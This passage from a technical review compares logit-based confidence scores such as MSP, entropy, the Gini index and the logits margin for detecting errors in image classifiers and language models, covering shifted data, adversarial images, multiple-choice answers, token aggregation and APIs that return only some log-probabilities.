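| Max logit | 24.7 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 14.4 |

On these classifiers, MSP, the Gini index and the logits margin are nearly interchangeable, with or without the shift. The margin also loses its large advantage at low coverage. Over coverages up to 10 per cent on the mixed iWildCam data, its average error rate is 1.84 per cent, against 1.38 for MSP and 1.34 for entropy. Max logit fails badly on the wildlife photographs but not on the reviews. The reviews have only five classes, so the softmax-based scores can differ less from one another.

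Entropy's lead on the Amazon reviews is so small that it would rarely matter in practice, but it fits an older result. In *Useful Confidence Measures*, Yona, Feder and Laish (2022) compared scores for Transformer text classifiers on shifted data. When the outputs were not adjusted, the largest probability alone was a poor choice, and entropy did surprisingly well. Adjusting the outputs with ordinary held-out data narrowed the gap.

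Liang and colleagues trained a SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10, a network with an extra output that learns when to reject inputs. They compared this learned score with the logit-based scores on the same network, and published only the risk-coverage curves. On ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the logits margin did about as well as the learned score, and both beat MSP. On ImageNet, where SelectiveNet used a ResNet-34, the logits margin and MSP were about equal, and both beat the learned score.

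All these tests measure only how the scores rank predictions. Liang and colleagues leave open how to choose a threshold that still gives the intended error rate after the data has changed.

### When the logits themselves mislead

Every logit-based score fails if a change to the input makes the network confident in a wrong answer. Kalita and Singh studied whether also measuring the consistency of predictions can help in such cases. They made six small changes to each image (a two-degree rotation, slight changes in brightness and contrast, faint noise, a mild blur and JPEG compression) and ran the network on each version. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of the six versions that keep the original prediction, and one minus the average change in MSP.

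On ordinary images this was worse than simply using the logits. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, added a new last layer for each of four smaller data sets, and obtained these average AUROCs for detecting errors:

| MSP | Logits margin | Negative entropy | Consistency score | Max logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.876** | 0.874 | 0.870 | 0.819 | 0.804 | 0.784 |

The logits margin helps explain why. For a small change to flip the prediction, the predicted class's logit must fall, or a rival's must rise, by enough to close the gap between them. If the first falls by a and the second rises by b, the prediction can flip only if a + b is at least the logits margin m. Since a + b is never more than √2 times √(a² + b²), a flip requires

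m ≤ √2 × (length of the change in the logit vector).

With a margin of 3, for example, the logits have to move by at least 2.12. The original logits already contain the margin, so the test adds information only if right and wrong predictions with the same logits tend to move by different amounts. On ordinary images, the size of the movement barely distinguished right from wrong predictions with similar margins (AUROC 0.515).

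The scores mostly performed similarly on corrupted images. Kalita and Singh ran fourteen networks trained on CIFAR-10 on all 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. MSP had an AUROC of 0.835, DOCTOR's Gini score 0.836, entropy 0.837 and the consistency score 0.828. On the four noise corruptions, however, average MSP exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points, so a threshold chosen on clean images would accept far more errors than intended. The consistency score beat the logits margin on these corruptions by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC. The blur test alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

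This gain is hard to use in practice. When Kalita and Singh combined the consistency measures with the ordinary confidence scores, the combination gained 0.13 in AUROC on noisy images if they fitted it on labelled examples of the same corruption, but only 0.009 if they fitted it on clean images alone.

An adversarial attack distorts a network's logits by making tiny changes to the pixels, chosen to increase the network's loss. Kalita and Singh attacked the same fourteen networks with a standard method and tested whether each score could separate clean images from attacked ones. The columns give the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

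| AUROC, clean against attacked | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Energy | 0.366 | 0.106 | 0.022 |
| Consistency score | **0.829** | **0.800** | **0.726** |

An AUROC of 0.023 means that attacked images almost always get a higher MSP than clean ones. None of the usual scores fixes this, because the attack leaves the network very confident in the wrong class. The consistency score does much better because the attacked predictions are fragile. A measure of how far the network's internal features move under the same six changes does even better, at 0.89 to 0.94.

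An attacker who knows about the consistency check can try to evade it. Kalita and Singh added a second objective to the attack, which was to keep the wrong prediction stable under the six changes. With the greatest weight on stability and a pixel limit of 4, the consistency score's AUROC for detecting attacks fell from 0.81 to 0.09. But only 6 per cent of these attacks still changed the prediction, compared with 98 per cent without the second objective. They did not try stronger attacks of this kind and do not claim that the check is secure.

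## The scores applied to language models

A language model is also a classifier, one that predicts the next token. At each step it outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains more than a hundred thousand words and pieces of words. Anyone with those logits can calculate all six scores at each step, but they first have to decide which tokens count as classes and how to turn the scores of many tokens into one score for an answer.

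### Answer letters or the whole vocabulary

In a multiple-choice test, the model usually answers with a letter, so one token contains the whole answer. The softmax can run over the entire vocabulary or over only the valid letters. Suppose that over the entire vocabulary, A, B, C and D get probabilities of 0.42, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.07, and the word "The", which would start a full sentence, gets 0.30. A softmax over only the letters divides their probabilities by their total, 0.70, which gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. On a second question, A gets 0.54, B gets 0.46 and every other token gets zero.

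| Score | First question, whole vocabulary | First question, letters only | Second question, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Negative entropy | −1.37 | −1.09 | −0.69 |
| Negative Gini index | −0.70 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| Logits margin, A against B | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.16 |

MSP ranks the second question higher when computed over the whole vocabulary, but this order reverses when it is computed over the letters alone. The whole-vocabulary MSP equals the letters-only MSP multiplied by the total probability on letters, so it also drops when the model puts probability on tokens that start a reply in another format. The logits margin between A and B is the same either way, because restricting the vocabulary to letters divides both probabilities by the same total. However, a program that takes the top two tokens of the whole vocabulary will compare A with "The" and get a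 margin of 0.34.

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) computes the softmax over the whole vocabulary, while *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) computes MSP and entropy for DeepSeek-v3.2 over only the answer options.

More than one token can stand for the same option. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, found that Jais-adapted-7B-chat, a model built for Arabic, often answered Arabic questions with an Arabic letter. Latin letters held only 48 per cent of the probability on average, and adding the Arabic ones raised this to 93 per cent. Including them changed the predicted option on 35 per cent of 4,927 questions but barely affected accuracy (0.297 and 0.308) or the AUROC of the logits margin (0.592 and 0.579). When an option has two spellings, their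 probabilities have to be added before the options are compared, so the margin depends on more than two logits.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh tested fourteen chat models on five data sets: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. They phrased each question in two ways, which made about 600,000 prompts in all. They measured MSP and max logit at the token that gave the answer. The table gives AUROC for six of the models, averaged over data sets and phrasings.

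| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, max logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | **57.3%** | 55.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | **71.2%** | 68.9% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% | **65.2%** |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% | **62.4%** |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | **81.7%** | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | not available |

MSP beat max logit on ten of the twelve models that allowed the comparison, with an average AUROC of 64.2 per cent against 62.0. The gap between the two scores was much smaller than on the ImageNet networks.

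More accurate models also tended to have confidence scores that better separated correct answers from wrong ones. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83 for MSP and 0.91 for max logit, though the max logit figure excludes the two OpenAI models. These correlations measure how closely AUROC follows accuracy, so the higher value for max logit doesn't mean it is the better score. Calibration error had no clear correlation with accuracy (−0.21).

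The ranking was good enough to help decide when a model should abstain. Plaut and colleagues gave one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deducted two for a wrong answer. They used only 20 labelled questions to choose each threshold. Abstaining when MSP was low raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per hundred questions, and Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5. Using max logit instead raised Llama 3 70B's score to 42.4.

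All fourteen models are now old, and the study did not test the margins, entropy or the Gini index. Mariya's comparison from November 2026 also tests the logits margin, using 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions. It computes the softmax over the valid options only. Its "margin" is the difference between the top two log-scores, which equals the logits margin.

| AUROC | Logits margin | MSP |
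|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, English | 0.734 | **0.736** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Arabic | 0.646 | **0.648** |
| Jais-adapted-7B-chat, English | 0.600 | **0.615** |
| Jais-adapted-7B-chat, Arabic | 0.579 | **0.595** |

MSP does slightly better than the margin in all four settings. The differences are negligible for Qwen, and even for Jais the two scores' confidence intervals overlap. MSP is also slightly better on AURC, with 0.248 against 0.249 for the margin on Qwen in English, and 0.520 against 0.529 on Jais.

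Qwen's two scores probably agree so closely because its logits are large. Its MSP was above 0.99 on 69 per cent of the English questions, although it answered only 66 per cent of those correctly. Such extreme probabilities put it near the low-temperature limit, where MSP and the logits margin rank predictions identically. Jais had an average MSP of about 0.61, so the less likely options can affect its MSP more. Both models were overconfident, unlike the ImageNet classifiers on which the logits margin had its largest advantage. The questions also had only four to six options, so the margin had far fewer unlikely classes to ignore than on ImageNet.

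Neither score could compensate for a weak model. When each model answered only the fifth of the English questions on which its margin was largest, Qwen's error rate fell from 44 to 10 per cent, but Jais's fell only from 63 to 45 per cent. Jais also chose option C on 49 per cent of the English questions, although C was right on only 22 per cent, so some of its confidence may reflect a preference for that letter.

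### From token scores to one score for an answer

An answer with several tokens has a score for each one. The Python library scorio can take the mean, minimum or maximum of MSP, the margins or entropy over the answer. *Functional Entropy* (2026) includes the average softmax margin, which it calls the "probability margin", and the lowest token probability among its scores for generated code. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) similarly combines token-level sums of squared probabilities, or negative entropies, into a score for the whole answer.

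The mean and the minimum can rank answers in opposite orders. Suppose one answer has nineteen tokens with an MSP of 0.99 and one with 0.40, and another has twenty tokens at 0.95. The first answer has the higher mean (0.96 against 0.95), but the second has a much higher minimum (0.95 against 0.40). The minimum is the better choice if the low-scoring token is the name or number that the user asked for. If the token is only a harmless choice between "big" and "large", the minimum penalises the answer unnecessarily, and a long answer has more chances to contain such a token.

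Replacing MSP with its logarithm never changes the ranking of single predictions, but it can change the ranking when scores are averaged over tokens. Two tokens with MSPs of 0.99 and 0.50 have a higher mean MSP than two tokens at 0.72 (0.745 against 0.72), but a lower mean log (−0.35 against −0.33). Taking the minimum instead of the mean preserves the ranking, because the logarithm is an increasing function and the token with the lowest MSP also has the lowest log.

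The average logits margin, like the margin of a single prediction, gives the same ranking at every temperature. But a few tokens with very large margins can hide a token whose top two logits are nearly equal. The softmax margin cannot exceed 1, so extremely easy tokens raise its average little more than moderately easy ones do.

Adding log-probabilities instead of averaging them makes the score depend on the answer's length, since each extra token can only lower the total. This can help when length predicts correctness. In *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026), length alone predicted whether answers were right with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.85 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but only 0.48 to 0.63 on the easier school problems of GSM8K. A total that does well on hard mathematics may therefore do so largely because it reflects length.

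When a model samples its tokens at random, the token it writes isn't always the most probable one, so MSP may be the probability of a token that never appears in the answer. Likelihood scores use the probability of the written token instead. The two agree only if the model always picks the top token.

### Confidence in a token is not confidence in a claim

A token's probability is how likely the model is to write that token next, given the preceding text. Asked for a prime number below ten, a model could give 2, 3, 5 and 7 a probability of 0.25 each. MSP is then 0.25 and both margins are 0, although all four answers are correct. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) points out that when a question has several correct answers, they have to share the probability.

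Many tokens are easy to predict whether or not the sentence is true. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the later pieces of a word have higher confidence than the first piece, probably because the first piece leaves few likely continuations. Digits had a typical MSP of about 0.98, and word-like tokens about 0.77, so an answer full of numbers can look more confident than one in prose. Giving each type of token equal weight improved the ranking for most of the five models they tested, but leaving out the later pieces of words did not help consistently.

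In a long chain of reasoning, the answer token can have almost no effect on mean entropy. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that in chains of 602 tokens, including the answer token changed the mean by only 0.0005, although the token's own entropy differed from the mean by 0.17. Bahuguna concludes that the mean mostly measures how fluent the text is.

One remedy is to score only the tokens that contain the answer. *The First Token Knows* (2026) uses entropy at the first token with real content, skipping spaces and openings such as "Answer:". In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the token log-probability reached an AUROC of 0.80, but only when averaged over the answer field. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) instead scores the whole answer, using the spread of token entropies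 as well as their mean so that averaging doesn't hide a few very uncertain tokens.

Scoring the answer token doesn't solve the problem if the model has already reasoned its way to a wrong conclusion. Bahuguna had Qwen2.5-7B answer 198 hard science questions 64 times each, and measured the logits margin between the answer letters. Even among answers that disagreed with the model's most common answer to the same question, the median margin was at least 20.4. A margin of 20.4 means the chosen letter is about 700 million times as probable as the runner-up. The written reasoning has already settled which letter comes next, so the margin is a poor indicator of whether that reasoning was sound.

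### Comparisons on the same long answers

Zhou and Zhu's study is the most useful recent comparison because it applies four scores to the same answers. It tests two sizes of Qwen3, two of Gemma 4, and GPT-OSS-20B on questions from two AIME mathematics contests and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Each score is an average over all tokens. The "logit gap" is the top logit minus the twentieth-largest, so it isn't the logits margin. Entropy uses only the top 20 tokens. The table gives AUROC over all answers to all questions.

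| Model | Logit gap, first to twentieth | Negative entropy | Log MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | **0.866** | 0.736 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-32B | **0.846** | 0.737 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | **0.836** | 0.833 | 0.835 |
| Gemma 4-26B | **0.763** | 0.588 | 0.562 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | **0.684** | 0.639 | 0.631 |
| Average | **0.799** | 0.707 | 0.697 |

The fourth score, self-certainty, is the average negative log-probability of the top 20 tokens, and did almost as well as the logit gap (0.797). Both depend heavily on tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, unlikely classes made the ranking worse, so this image-classification result doesn't carry over directly to language models. A possible reason is that MSP is already close to 1 for most tokens, whereas the gap to an unlikely token keeps varying.

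Zhou and colleagues did not test the top-two margin. The closest score they tested was the gap between the first- and third-ranked tokens, measured on a separate set of answers. It did only slightly worse than the gap between the first and twentieth, so the top-two margin might also do well.

These AUROCs mostly reflect differences between questions. About 99 per cent of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer came from different questions, so a score could achieve a high AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones. Among answers to the same question, average AUROC was 0.615 for the logit gap, 0.532 for entropy and 0.528 for log MSP. Selective classification depends on comparing answers to different questions, but the scores are much weaker at comparing answers to the same question, which is what picking the best of several answers requires. Bahuguna likewise found that margins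 above 10 were about 6 percentage points more common among right answers than wrong ones over the whole benchmark, but found no clear difference within a question.

Ren, Rosenfeld and Thompson (2026) compared the average softmax margin, Gini index and entropy as weights for voting in *Early Signals, Strong Decisions*. Qwen3-8B answered problems from four mathematics contests many times each, and more confident answers got more weight. With the largest computing budget, the choice between these scores made no practical difference to accuracy, which was 68.18 per cent with the softmax margin, 68.21 with the Gini index and 68.34 with entropy. Ordinary majority voting reached 68.24.

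However, equal voting accuracy is weak evidence that scores rank answers equally well. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five answers are the same wrong answer, each with a score of 1, and the fifth is right, with a score of 2. The scores rank the answers perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2.

A score with a good average AUROC may also fail to meet an operator's strict error limit. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. Entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate down to 15 per cent at any useful coverage, but they could when combined with a trained probe that predicts correctness.

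### What an interface has to return

Many users access language models through an interface that returns log-probabilities but not logits. They cannot compute max logit, which is why Plaut and colleagues have no max logit results for the OpenAI models. They can still compute the logits margin as the difference between two log-probabilities.

Interfaces often return only the most probable tokens. When *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) appeared, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20. The paper puts the missing probability into a single "other" token, while *HALT* (2026) rescales the top 20 probabilities to sum to one. Suppose an interface returns only two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1, and a thousand hidden tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally. The entropy of the full distribution is 1.33 nats, but it comes out as 0.64 with the "other" token and 0.35 with rescaling.

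| Calculation | MSP | Negative entropy | Negative Gini index | Logits margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.80 | −1.33 | −0.35 | 2.08 |
| Hidden tokens merged into "other" | 0.80 | −0.64 | −0.34 | 2.08 |
| Returned tokens rescaled to sum to one | 0.89 | −0.35 | −0.20 | 2.08 |

Missing probabilities distort entropy the most, and both shortcuts make the model look more confident than it is. The Gini index is easy to approximate by leaving the returned probabilities as they are and ignoring the hidden ones. If the top K tokens are visible and the hidden ones have total probability R, no hidden token can have a probability above (1 − R)/K. The error is the sum of the hidden tokens' squared probabilities, which is at most R(1 − R)/K and therefore never more than 1/(4K). With 20 visible tokens, that is at most 0.0125. The error in entropy can be much larger, since a probability of 0.1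 spread evenly over 150,000 hidden tokens would contribute 1.42 nats.

A short list of log-probabilities can still be enough for a trained detector. Moslonka and Garnier (2025) report high performance with about ten per token in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, but their method learns from labelled answers, so it is not an untuned score.

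For multiple choice, the list of returned tokens may omit the runner-up letter. Bahuguna's interface returned five tokens per position, and for 261 of 12,672 answers those five included fewer than two option letters. A missing letter can't be more probable than the last token on the list, so the gap between the top letter and that token is a lower bound on the margin. Bahuguna records it as a bound because treating it as the actual margin would understate the model's confidence where that confidence is highest.
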